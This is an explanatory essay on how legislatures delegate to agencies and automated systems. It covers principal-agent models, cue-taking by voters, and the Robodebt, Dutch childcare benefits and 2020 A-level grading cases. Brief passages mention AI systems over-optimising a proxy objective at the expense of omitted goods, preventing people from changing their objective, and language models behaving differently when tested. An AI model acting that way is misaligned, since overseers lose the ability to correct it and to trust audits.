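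*Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) also drops the assumption that the principal knows how likely each circumstance is, but still assumes that it knows the agent's preferences. A principal using a trained model may have the opposite problem, with years of records on fraud but little idea what the software will favour. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) studies a principal that delegates many decisions to an agent whose preferences are uncertain. To protect itself against the worst kind of agent, the principal can ask for a ranking or impose a quota or a budget. If an agency's quota is exactly 500 investigations, it doesn't matter whether its software is harsh or lenient overall, because either way the best choice is to investigate the 500 most suspicious claims. A quota would not correct software that ranks claimants on the wrong grounds, such as treating foreign names as suspicious.

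### Asking for advice instead

A legislature that doesn't trust an agency with a decision might ask the agency for advice and then decide for itself. But a biased adviser has a reason to exaggerate. In an example from a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, an adviser who favours military intervention hides this preference and tells the president that the conflict is very serious. A president who knows about the bias will discount the warning, so the adviser exaggerates more, and precise reports lose their value.

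Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an expert reveals when the expert can say anything without penalty and the principal cannot check it. In equilibrium, the expert reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, calculated the result for an expert with a bias of 0.1 on the same scale from 0 to 1. That expert reveals at most whether the truth is below or above 0.3. The principal then chooses the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 or 0.65.

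With these numbers, the expert has no reason to lie. When the truth is exactly 0.3, the expert wants 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, and so doesn't mind which the principal picks. When the truth is lower, the expert prefers 0.15, and when it is higher, 0.65. With any other cut-off, the expert would sometimes prefer to send the wrong message. The principal's average loss is 37/1200, or about 0.031, which is well below the 0.083 from deciding without advice but about three times the 0.01 from letting the expert decide. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the expert reveals nothing.

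*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than ask for advice, unless their conflict is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Delegating but keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, except when the conflict is extreme. This is a problem for legislators who hope to keep control by taking technical advice and then deciding for themselves. If an agency that likes its software tells them that a lower error rate is impossible, they may learn little more than that the agency would find a lower rate inconvenient. But the result assumes that legislators cannot check the agency's claim, and a rival expert or an audit could let them do so.

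### Objectives that leave something out

So far the agent has had one decision to make and the principal has cared about one result. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Suppose an agency pays its caseworkers a bonus for each fraud they find, but cannot measure how well they help eligible people correct their forms. Caseworkers then lose potential bonus money when they spend time helping people instead of looking for fraud, and a larger bonus makes the neglect worse. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a flat salary can be better than paying for the part of a job that is easy to measure, and that employers can sometimes avoid the problem by giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people.

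*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this research to AI systems that optimise measurable proxies. A caseworker on a flat salary may still help people out of kindness or professional pride, but software has no such motives and will sacrifice anything its objective omits for any gain in what the objective includes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse how much damage an omission can do. Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The overall benefit is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The designers find diversity and well-being hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximise only revenue and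 engagement. If neither of the omitted amounts can fall below zero, a feed could develop like this:

| | Start | Best point | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue | 2 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Engagement quality | 2 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Content diversity | 6.8 | 5 | 0 |
| Community well-being | 6.8 | 5 | 0 |
| What the system maximises | 4 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Overall benefit | 17.6 | 20 | 14.1 |

At first the system makes things better, because the feed had too little of what the system was set to increase. Then it increases that too far and leaves things worse than they were at the start, while its score rises throughout. A company that looked only at the score would see nothing wrong, and a trial that ended early would make the system look like a success.

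Their main theorem covers worlds in which the omitted goods can fall much further. If a system keeps optimising a fixed objective that leaves something out, it will eventually push overall benefit below any given level, however low, provided that the omitted good can fall far enough. This holds for every such objective if the set of possible worlds at or above each level of benefit is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This condition is plausible when resources are limited and people get less and less from each extra unit of the same thing.

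The theorem describes the end result of unlimited optimisation, and most software stops long before that. A weak system, or one that someone switches off at the right moment, may do only good. Many losses are also limited, and legislators can sometimes set the limit themselves. If they think of waiting times in advance, they can require that every claimant get a decision within two weeks, which limits how much a fraud system can slow decisions even if its objective doesn't mention waiting times.

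Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the system leave everything outside its objective unchanged, which works in their model but is hard when nobody has a full list of what to protect. The other is to update the objective regularly. People direct the system towards whatever they currently value most relative to the resources it requires, let it make limited progress, and then choose again. This guarantees improvement only if people can see how everything they care about is faring, and if the system doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than they can react, or prevent them from changing its objective. Canada reviews its inflation target every five years, but a news feed could move from the second column of the table to the third between two sessions of a legislature.

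### Tests on American legislation

Political scientists have tested parts of this theory, mainly the prediction that legislatures delegate more to agents who share their aims. They have no good direct measure of an agency's aims, so most compare unified government, in which one party controls both the legislature and the executive, with divided government. They assume that a unified government can more easily fill agencies with people who agree with the legislature, and so expect it to delegate more.

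David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran's 1999 book *Delegating Powers* examined 247 important federal laws from 1947 to 1992. They estimated how much discretion each law left the executive by combining the share of its provisions that delegated policymaking authority with the constraints it imposed. Jo reports that Congress delegated less under divided government, and that members were less likely to vote for delegation when the president came from the other party. Divided government also gave more power to independent agencies and commissions, according to Wikisum's reading notes on the book, *Epstein and O'Halloran. 1999. Delegating Powers*.

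In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan instead used the length of laws, assuming that a longer and more detailed law leaves an agency less discretion. They studied American states' laws from 1995 and 1996 on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, and concluded that states delegated more under unified government. Jo is not convinced. Huber and Shipan let the effect of a unified legislature vary with legislators' pay, then added two estimates to get the total effect. A reader can't tell whether that total differs from zero without knowing how the estimates were correlated. Craig Volden's study of a state welfare programme from 1935 to 1996 found no link between divided government and delegation.

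The evidence for the ally principle is therefore mixed, and some of the disagreement may come from how discretion is measured. A long law may restrict an agency or give it several new powers, so word count alone doesn't show how much discretion the agency has. Both measures are also based on the text of statutes. If a law doesn't mention software and a vendor then picks the fraud threshold, neither measure would include that choice as delegation by the legislature.

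### Where software differs from an agency

In the standard model, a single principal sets the terms and the agent can only accept or refuse them. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, point out that governments often have less power when they adopt AI, because they depend on outside vendors and standard products. A vendor has its own aims, which may include selling the same system to many agencies, keeping its methods secret and making it expensive to switch to a competitor. A legislature that compares only its own aims with the agency's overlooks the vendor, which may have chosen the target and the threshold. The agency can put incentives in the vendor's contract, but if it pays for each fraud detected, it recreates Holmström and Milgrom's problem in its own relationship with the vendor.

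The principal in the model can also take the decision back at any time. A government may not be able to, because it often replaces experienced staff when it automates their work. Suppose the legislature adopts the system with a loss of 10.25, even though deciding uninformed would give a loss of 9. The agency then lets go of the fraud specialists who used to brief the legislature, and *s* rises from 3 to 4. Deciding without the system would now give a loss of 16, so keeping it is the right choice, although adopting it was a mistake. Reviewers who compared the system only with the remaining alternative would approve it every time.

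Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success", since early gains in efficiency encourage governments to become dependent on AI. They tested reactions to it in a British survey experiment, using short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services run either by people or with AI. Descriptions that stressed AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions mentioned that AI decisions were hard to assess, reverse or challenge. Although participants were reacting to a few sentences rather than years of experience with such a system, they noticed a loss of control that a report on efficiency would leave out.

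Sanctions also work differently on software than on officials. An official who might lose their job has a reason to behave well even when nobody is watching. Rewards shape a model during training, but a finished system does not become more careful because a legislature has threatened to withdraw it. Michigan could have dismissed everyone in charge of MiDAS, and the software would have kept flagging the same claims until someone changed it. Sanctions can only work through people, such as the vendor's managers or the head of the agency, and those people need the authority and the technical means to alter the system.

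Software does have one advantage over an official, because an auditor can rerun it on old cases with one detail changed in each. For a simple fraud score, such tests could make *t* quite small at little expense. They would reduce *t* less for language models that behave differently when tested.

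## Overseeing experts through cues, complaints and audits

An auditor's test of a fraud system helps citizens only if the result reaches them in a form they can use. Few voters will read an audit, and most legislators will read a summary at best. They rely instead on cues, such as a union's endorsement of a bill or an industry's expensive campaign against it. A cue is a signal from a better-informed source that lets someone decide without knowing the details.

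### Car insurance on the California ballot

In November 1988 Californians voted on five rival car insurance initiatives. Neither major party had backed any of them, so voters couldn't follow their party. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader backed Proposition 103, which promised discounts for good drivers. Insurers backed Proposition 104, which would have introduced no-fault insurance, and Proposition 106, which would have limited lawyers' fees. The insurers spent more than $65 million, some of it through organisations that looked like consumer groups, while consumer activists spent $2 million. On election night, the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader's Prop. 103* reported that the industry's advertising had convinced many voters outside the Los Angeles area that Proposition 103 might raise their premiums. It still passed narrowly, and the other four failed.

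*Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) used an exit poll to test whether people who knew little about ballot initiatives could still vote like people who knew a lot. Its questions covered what each initiative would do and where the insurance industry stood on it. On Proposition 103, the gap between poorly informed and well-informed voters who knew the industry's position was 0.6 percentage points. For poorly informed voters who did not know the industry's position, the gap was 49 points.

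The blogger jbroad reanalysed the data 25 years later and found a flaw in the knowledge test, which gave credit for leaving wrong options blank. As a result, 56% of simulated guessers would have counted as well informed. jbroad instead gave a point for each correct answer and subtracted one for each wrong answer. The table shows the gap in percentage points, under this scoring, between each group's vote and that of voters who knew both the contents of the initiatives and the industry's position.

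| Initiative | Knew only the industry's position | Knew only the contents | Knew neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 8.4 | 22.1 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | 3.4 | 9.7 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | 6.4 | 10.2 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 8.4 | 29.2 | 35.2 |

The cue still helped more than knowing the contents, most clearly on Proposition 106. A voter might like the idea of limiting lawyers' fees but reconsider on learning that insurers, who face those lawyers in court, were paying for the campaign. With a stricter definition of "well informed", however, knowing the contents helped slightly more than the cue on Proposition 103. An exit poll also can't show that the cue caused the similarity, because voters who knew where the insurers stood may also have followed the campaign more closely.

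### Learning from someone who might lie

Lupia and Mathew McCubbins later worked out when a listener can learn from a speaker who is free to lie. In their model, set out in Lupia's slides *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (2004), a speaker says which of two options is better, and the listener then chooses one. The listener isn't sure whether the speaker knows which option is better or wants the same outcome.

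Suppose a listener has no idea which of two options is better. An informed adviser with the same interests tells the truth, an informed adviser with opposed interests lies, and an uninformed adviser is right half the time. If the adviser is informed with probability *k* and shares the listener's interests with probability *c*, the advice is right with probability ½ + *k*(*c* − ½). An adviser who is 90% likely to be informed and 80% likely to share the listener's interests is therefore right 77% of the time. If *c* is one half, the advice is no better than a guess, however likely the adviser is to be informed.

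Institutions can help listeners learn from speakers whose motives they doubt. If someone will check and correct a claim with probability *v*, an informed speaker's message is right with probability *v* + (1 − *v*)*c*, where *c* is the probability that the speaker shares the listener's interests. The listener can then learn even from a speaker who is 70% likely to be an opponent, if the chance of correction is above about 29%. A large enough penalty for lying also works, because it makes telling the truth the better option for an opponent. Costly effort is another clue, since a group that spends millions on a campaign probably has a lot at stake.

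Listeners are persuaded by a speaker they believe is friendly and informed, but they learn what they need to choose well only if that belief is correct. Lupia and McCubbins tested the model by paying people a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser, who may not have known how the coin had landed, called heads or tails, and hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser earned money when the listener was right or when the listener was wrong. Lupia concludes that people can choose competently without details in a range of such settings. Voters have a harder task because nobody tells them the odds that an adviser is on their side, and the Californian insurers spent money to make those odds look better than they were.

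### When cues don't help

In 2008 Californians voted on Proposition 7, which would have required utilities to generate half their energy from renewable sources by 2025. The utilities spent almost $30 million against it. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, questioned 1,002 voters as they left polling places in San Diego. They asked whether people wanted much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills and, several minutes later, how they had voted. About 26% had voted against their own stated preference. Knowing that the utilities opposed the measure made no difference, nor did knowing basic facts about it.

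Voters in San Diego who knew the cue voted much like those who knew the facts, as in Lupia's study. But Lupia used well-informed voters as the standard, while Burnett and colleagues compared votes with what people said they wanted and found that informed voters' choices matched their stated preferences no more often than anyone else's.

Mismatches were more common among people who favoured renewable energy, 36% of whom voted no, than among those who didn't, 12.5% of whom voted yes. Many voters may reject anything complicated to be safe. Others may have liked renewable energy but thought the measure was badly written, as some environmental groups did, including the Natural Resources Defense Council. If it was badly written, a supporter of renewable energy who knew only that the utilities opposed the measure had a misleading cue.

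Party cues can lead people to ignore a policy's contents altogether. In experiments that the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, American students judged either a generous or a strict welfare proposal. When they learned which party supported it, they followed their own party regardless of which version they had read, but believed they had judged it on its merits.

A voter also needs somebody to send the cue. Insurers and utilities spend tens of millions of dollars telling voters their positions, but nobody runs advertisements about the threshold in a benefits agency's fraud software, so legislators need another way to learn about it.

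### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that Congress mostly preferred a less visible form of oversight, which many American scholars had mistaken for neglect of the agencies it had created. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting offices and holding hearings. In the less visible form, "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to look for problems and raise them. Such means include access to information, the right to challenge decisions in court, and help for people who want to act together, according to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture.

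Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. Other people do most of the searching, the problems that come up are ones voters care about, and a legislator who solves one can take credit for it. Legislators also don't need to know how an agency works to notice that hundreds of constituents are angry with it.

Complaints are a poor measure of how often a system goes wrong. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims and flags 350 honest claimants and 150 fraudsters. If one in ten of each group complains, legislators will hear from 50 people, or 0.5% of claimants, and the agency can truthfully reply that 15 of them were committing fraud. An auditor who checked 100 flags at random would find that about 70 were wrong. But complaints can reveal problems that an auditor who only counts errors may miss, such as claimants being unable to get through on the phone.

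An alarm also does nothing unless someone responds to it. Individual legislators still have to decide to step in, and each may hope that a colleague will do it (Hall and Miler 2008). Intervention can be worth the trouble, since Feinstein finds in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on agencies' behaviour.

### Procedures that give people a voice

In articles from 1987 and 1989, McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that legislatures also control agencies through the procedures they impose on them. An American agency generally has to announce a planned rule, invite comments and respond to the evidence it receives. Affected groups therefore hear about the plan early enough to alert legislators before the agency has committed itself. Legislators can also design the procedures to protect particular groups, for example by giving them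 seats on an advisory panel or by making the agency prove its case against them. To do this, legislators have to know whose objections they want to hear, but they don't have to work out the right policy in advance.

A fraud threshold can escape these procedures because it is a setting in a product the agency bought, and nobody announces it as a rule. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that audits and human review often come too late for the same reason. By the time anyone sees the results, the agency has already fixed the goals and trade-offs that produced them, and the system may be working as its designers intended. Santoro wants legislatures to set basic limits in advance and agencies to award contracts only to vendors that show how their systems stay within those limits.

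Early control also has weaknesses. Some harms, such as the racial bias in Twitter's hate speech tool, may become visible only once a system is in use. The groups that respond to official notices also tend to have lawyers on staff, while people on unemployment benefits rarely have access to a lawyer.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency pays benefits every fortnight, and recipients report what they earned in each one. The tax office records annual earnings. From 2015, a government scheme that became known as Robodebt divided people's annual earnings by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and spent the other half on benefits while correctly reporting no earnings. The tax office would record A$26,000, the system would average this to A$1,000 a fortnight, and the student would seem to have hidden A$13,000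 of earnings while on benefits. People then had to disprove these debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

The averaged figure was a bad proxy for the fortnightly income of anybody with irregular work. A lay person can see this without knowing how the software works. Lawyers at the social services department, which was responsible for the policy, advised in 2014 that the method didn't fit the law, but the cabinet approved the scheme as a budget measure the following year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell, an official at the department that was to run the scheme, intentionally misled social services officials while they were preparing the proposal for ministers.

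Complaints became widespread after the agency moved the process online in 2016. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, recipients, community lawyers, frontline staff and journalists raised the problem, and the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the social services department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman about the scheme. The Ombudsman's report that April recommended improvements but did not declare the scheme unlawful, and the government used it to defend the scheme. A few months later, a Senate committee called for the scheme to be suspended, but the government continued it.

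People who appealed to a tribunal often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many first-level rulings rejected income averaging. But each ruling covered only one person's debt, and the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level. An appeal by the government could have led to a published decision from a higher level, but the government didn't appeal and kept using income averaging on everyone else.

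Victoria Legal Aid eventually took recipients' cases to the Federal Court. The government cancelled one woman's debt before the court could rule on it. In November 2019, almost three years after the public outcry, it conceded that the debt in a second case was invalid and stopped raising debts from averaged income alone.

The Australian government agreed to withdraw about A$1.763 billion in debts raised under the robodebt scheme and refund about A$751 million to 381,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). In that judgment, the Federal Court of Australia called the scheme a "shameful chapter" and approved a further A$112 million settlement. Mothers of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation. People who want an individual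 assessment will start receiving their money in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

The consequences for those in charge were slow and mostly mild. Scott Morrison, who had started the scheme as a minister, apologised for it as prime minister in June 2020. A year later Shorten (2021), an opposition politician, complained that no minister had lost their job over it. The inquiry began only after a new government won the 2022 election, and the welfare agency's problems with the Ombudsman help to explain why the inquiry needed such strong powers. The government gave it more than 958,000 documents and 115 witnesses testified, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Sixteen people went before the Australian Public Service Commission, as Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* reports. In March 2026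 the anti-corruption commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it did not refer them to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence for a criminal court. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it cleared the other four people it had investigated, including Morrison, and blamed his failure to notice the misleading advice on shortcomings in the departments.

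Plenty of individuals complained, but their complaints did not lead to a judgment on the rule itself. The tribunal could cancel a debt without stopping the scheme, while the Ombudsman examined the whole scheme but depended on officials for information. Several of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address this gap. The commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level rulings with wider implications, and that officials bring significant rulings to the head of the department. It also proposed legally requiring public servants to help the Ombudsman, setting up a body to audit automated decisions, and giving independent experts access to the rules and algorithms behind those decisions. The government has since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

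### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefits in advance and checks the claims afterwards. Parents have to pay part of the cost of childcare. Under the authority's reading of the law, parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share lost the whole year's benefit. Someone who had received €10,000 and was €100 short in receipts could owe all €10,000. From 2013 the authority also used a model trained on past cases to flag risky applications. Amnesty International later reported that the model used non-Dutch citizenship as a risk factor, and that the officials who reviewed the flagged applications didn't know why the model had flagged them.

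In 2014 the authority stopped payments to hundreds of families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. Their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, complained to the authority and went to court, but struggled to get complete files. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on 232 of these families, called their treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. That same year Sandra Palmen, one of the authority's legal advisers, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them, but her managers set the memo aside.

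The parents' appeals also reached the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, which could have changed the rule for everybody. It upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. By then two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, had spent more than a year pressing ministers for answers, with help from reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL. The junior minister responsible resigned that December. A year later a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice and blamed ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the courts.

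The government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and stayed in office. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. Many had lost their savings or homes while they waited, and some were still waiting for a full settlement years later.

In the Netherlands, the failure lay in how the court and parliament judged the policy. The Australian government avoided a clear ruling, which would have ended its scheme, whereas the Dutch court did rule and sided with the tax authority. The Dutch parliament was also slow to condemn a policy it had encouraged. After news in 2013 that gangs had been using Bulgarians' names to claim Dutch benefits, politicians of most parties had demanded tougher action against fraud. An audit of the risk model could have revealed discrimination, but it would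 not have changed the rule that imposed ruinous debts for small gaps in paperwork.

Victims in both countries received separate letters at different times, and many assumed that they had made a mistake. British school leavers, by contrast, all got their grades from an algorithm on the same morning in August 2020, and their protests forced the government to drop those grades within days. Routine audits may be needed more when a system harms people one at a time than when it harms a whole year group at once.

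### Legislatures with their own experts

In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to have a source of technical facts independent of the agencies it oversaw. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, supervised the office. Its staff consulted panels of outside experts and interested groups, and wrote reports that laid out the options and their likely effects without recommending one. Elected politicians therefore still chose the goals, much as Christiano's division of labour requires.

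The office produced about 750 reports, but a new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995, when it cost around $22 million a year. Critics said it took too long and duplicated the work of other bodies, and some Republicans thought it was biased, partly because it had doubted that missile defence would work. A body that advises politicians on contested technology can lose its funding even when its advice is correct. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could revive the office by funding it again.

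Other bodies have taken over parts of the work of the former Office of Technology Assessment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, began making technology assessments in 2002 and set up a science and technology team in 2019. Besides explaining the technology, it can investigate an agency's system, which the old office was not designed to do. In Britain, a small parliamentary office has written short briefings on science and technology for members since 1989.

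Whether politicians use such advice depends on the subject. Martin Baekgaard and colleagues reported in 2019 on survey experiments in which 954 Danish politicians interpreted simple figures on the performance of public and private services. The politicians often misread figures that went against their views on privatisation, and giving them more evidence made the bias worse. In Brazil, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, which raised the chance that a town would use such letters by 10 percentage points. Reminder letters serve a goal that nearly every mayor shares, while Danish parties have fought over privatisation for decades. If the same holds for automated systems, expert staff will help legislators more in estimating a fraud-detection system's error rates than in agreeing on how many wrongful investigations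 are acceptable.

Ireland's parliament chose to build its knowledge of AI through a committee of politicians, the Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee's first interim report, in December 2025, made 85 recommendations, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). They included making the committee permanent, creating a national register of AI risks, requiring impact assessments for high-risk systems in public services, and giving more money to the nine agencies that protect human rights under the EU's AI Act. Every public body that uses AI in its services would also have to publish a yearly report on the benefits, the disadvantages and any inequalities found.

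Such reports would give the committee something to examine every year without waiting for complaints. But each public body would be reporting on itself, and Australian officials showed how far an agency may go to protect a scheme it depends on.

The committee can recommend these changes but can't impose them. Its first report and its second, in June 2026, both called for a citizens' assembly on AI. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that James Geoghegan, the committee's vice chair and a member of one of the governing parties, publicly urged the government to set one up. A permanent committee could at least keep asking. Two members of parliament helped the Dutch parents a good deal because they stayed with one subject long enough to recognise an evasive answer.

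### Who should answer, and to whom

The public may also care who gives the explanations and who judges them. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 978 people in China to imagine that their city used an AI system to calculate a welfare payment, which staff would then confirm. The researchers varied who had to answer for mistakes (the AI system itself, the company's developers or the officials who operated it) and who supervised (political leaders, experts or citizens). Each participant read three versions and rated them for trust, fairness and acceptability on seven-point scales.

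Participants trusted the arrangement most when the officials operating the system were held accountable for it, and least when the AI system was. Trust was about 0.3 points higher when officials were accountable than when developers were. Citizens were the most trusted supervisors, 0.12 points ahead of political leaders and 0.18 ahead of experts. Wang and colleagues had expected people to prefer experts, since citizens might struggle with the technology. They suggest that Chinese participants may see experts as close to the government, so the result could differ elsewhere.

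These differences are small, but nothing went wrong in the story participants read, and people may care more after a loss. In three experiments with 1,135 participants, also in China, *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* found that accountability mattered most to people's sense of legitimacy when an AI decision caused them a loss. When the outcome was good, they cared more about whether the system was effective.

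People's trust in citizen supervisors doesn't show that citizens would supervise well. Robodebt's victims understood the flaw in income averaging early on, but they couldn't make officials hand over the legal advice from 2014. A citizens' panel would need the power to demand documents, and staff who could understand them.

Making operators answer also risks blaming caseworkers for a minister's policy or a vendor's default setting, because caseworkers deal with claimants but seldom choose the target or the threshold. Automation may also protect the people at the top. Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness*, found in an experiment with 1,098 Chinese citizens that people assigned less blame for an error when AI had made the decision or helped with it. If voters elsewhere react similarly, a minister who automates a harsh policy will lose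 less political support over its mistakes than one who has staff carry it out, and will have less reason to look for them.

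## What must be explained for the public to judge a system

Anyone who supervises an automated system, whether a legislative committee or a panel of citizens, has to start from someone's explanation of it. Suppose a government uses a model to decide who gets a residence permit, and the model rejects a nurse. Officials could tell her that she would have got the permit with another £3,000 in the bank. They could publish the model's inputs and how much each one counts. Or they could tell the public what the model is for, how many suitable applicants it wrongly rejects, and which nationalities it rejects most often.

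The message about the £3,000 is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change in the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Publishing the inputs and their influence on the decision is disclosure of the model's workings, which is what people usually mean by transparency. Telling the country about the system's goals, mistakes and effects is a system-level justification. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that citizens need system-level justifications to hold anyone to account, and that the other two make them more dependent on the state or on experts.

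| Explanation | What a citizen can do with it | Whom the citizen has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Try to get a different decision next time | The officials and designers who chose the advice |
| Disclosure of the workings | Look for errors and bias, usually with technical help | The experts who interpret the model |
| System-level justification | Judge the goal and the trade-offs, and organise with others who lose from them | Whoever checks the facts in it |

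### Advice about a single decision

Counterfactuals are popular partly because they are easy to produce and anybody can understand them. A developer can find one by changing the inputs until the output changes, without revealing trade secrets or other people's data. Defenders also argue that counterfactuals help people plan their lives, since someone who knows what a bureaucracy requires can work towards it.

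Pamuk agrees that a correct counterfactual increases what a person can do, but objects that it also gives the state more power over that person. The nurse could probably have qualified in several ways, but the usual methods produce only a few counterfactuals, and some of the best produce just one. If the designers choose the change they think is best for her, they are paternalistic. If they choose the smallest change or a random one, they may ignore her interests. She doesn't know the reasons for the rejection, so she has to take the advice on authority.

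Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency whose model generates advice for parents on how to keep their children, such as by stopping drinking, getting mental health treatment or moving house. Few parents would feel free to refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them. Social workers already give similar advice, but parents can argue with them. Parents who comply with a model also make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

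Counterfactuals given as advice leave out changes that nobody can make, such as a change of race, but voters may need to hear about those changes most. The nurse can't act on "You would have got the permit if you had been born in Canada", but the public would learn a lot about the system from it. An auditor could check whether the same was true of thousands of old applications and publish the totals, so that the public could use them to judge the government.

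### Publishing the workings

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires extensive disclosure, including a model's architecture and the information needed to interpret its output. To explain a complex model, engineers often build a simpler surrogate that imitates it and shows which inputs seem to matter most. Someone has to decide which parts of the original the surrogate should imitate closely, and an expert who wants to hide one part can leave it out while explaining the rest clearly.

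Interpreting the results also takes training. Officials often lack it and hire outside experts, who may work for the company that built the system. Citizens who want to question their government then depend on unelected experts with interests of their own. In *Seeing without knowing*, an article Pamuk draws on, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford similarly question whether seeing a system is enough to understand or govern it.

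Pamuk still prefers disclosure to secrecy. How much disclosure helps lay people depends on how complicated the system is. Lay people could see the flaw in Robodebt's income averaging without an expert, but they would learn nothing from the parameters of a large neural network.

### Five things officials could justify

Pamuk distinguishes five aspects of an automated decision that somebody could justify:

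1. Why this person received this decision.
2. Why the rule or algorithm behind it is justified.
3. Why the system optimises this particular measure.
4. How its developers trained it to do so, and how well it works.
5. How it affects different groups, and relations between them.

Counterfactuals and disclosure mostly concern the first two. Pamuk wants officials to focus on the other three, because people can judge them even when the link between inputs and outputs makes no intuitive sense. For example, a benefits agency would have to defend using mismatched dates as a proxy for fraud, admit that 350 of its 500 flags were wrong, and report whether seasonal workers got more than their share of the errors. Such figures also help people with the same grievance find each other.

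The officials who buy and use the system would have to give the justification, and its designers would have to answer for some choices. The officials could appeal to their own party's values, since Pamuk doesn't expect everyone to accept the reasons. But accountability requires officials to give their reasons in a forum that can question them and impose consequences.

### England's A-level grades

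In 2020 the British government cancelled A-levels, the exams that decide university places, because of the pandemic. Teachers in England instead submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, expected these grades to be generous, so it adjusted them with an algorithm. According to Research Professional News, the algorithm used each school's recent results and its students' earlier attainment.

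Suppose 20 students at a school took chemistry, and these data implied two A*s, four As, six Bs, five Cs, two Ds and an E. The two students whom the teachers ranked highest would get an A*, the next four would get an A, and the student ranked last would get an E, even if the teachers had expected a C. An exceptional student could lose a grade because earlier students at the school had done badly. Statistics like these are unreliable for very small classes, so Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades for those classes. That favoured private schools, which have more small classes.

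The results came out on 13 August. Ofqual had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades and raised 2.26%, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). AACRAO, an American association of university registrars, noted that pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds did worst. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the grades "robust". Students protested, and on 17 August the government gave everyone the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Scotland had already abandoned its own calculated grades, which had lowered about a quarter of results in its Higher exams. The head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant in the education department left their posts, while the education secretary kept his for another year.

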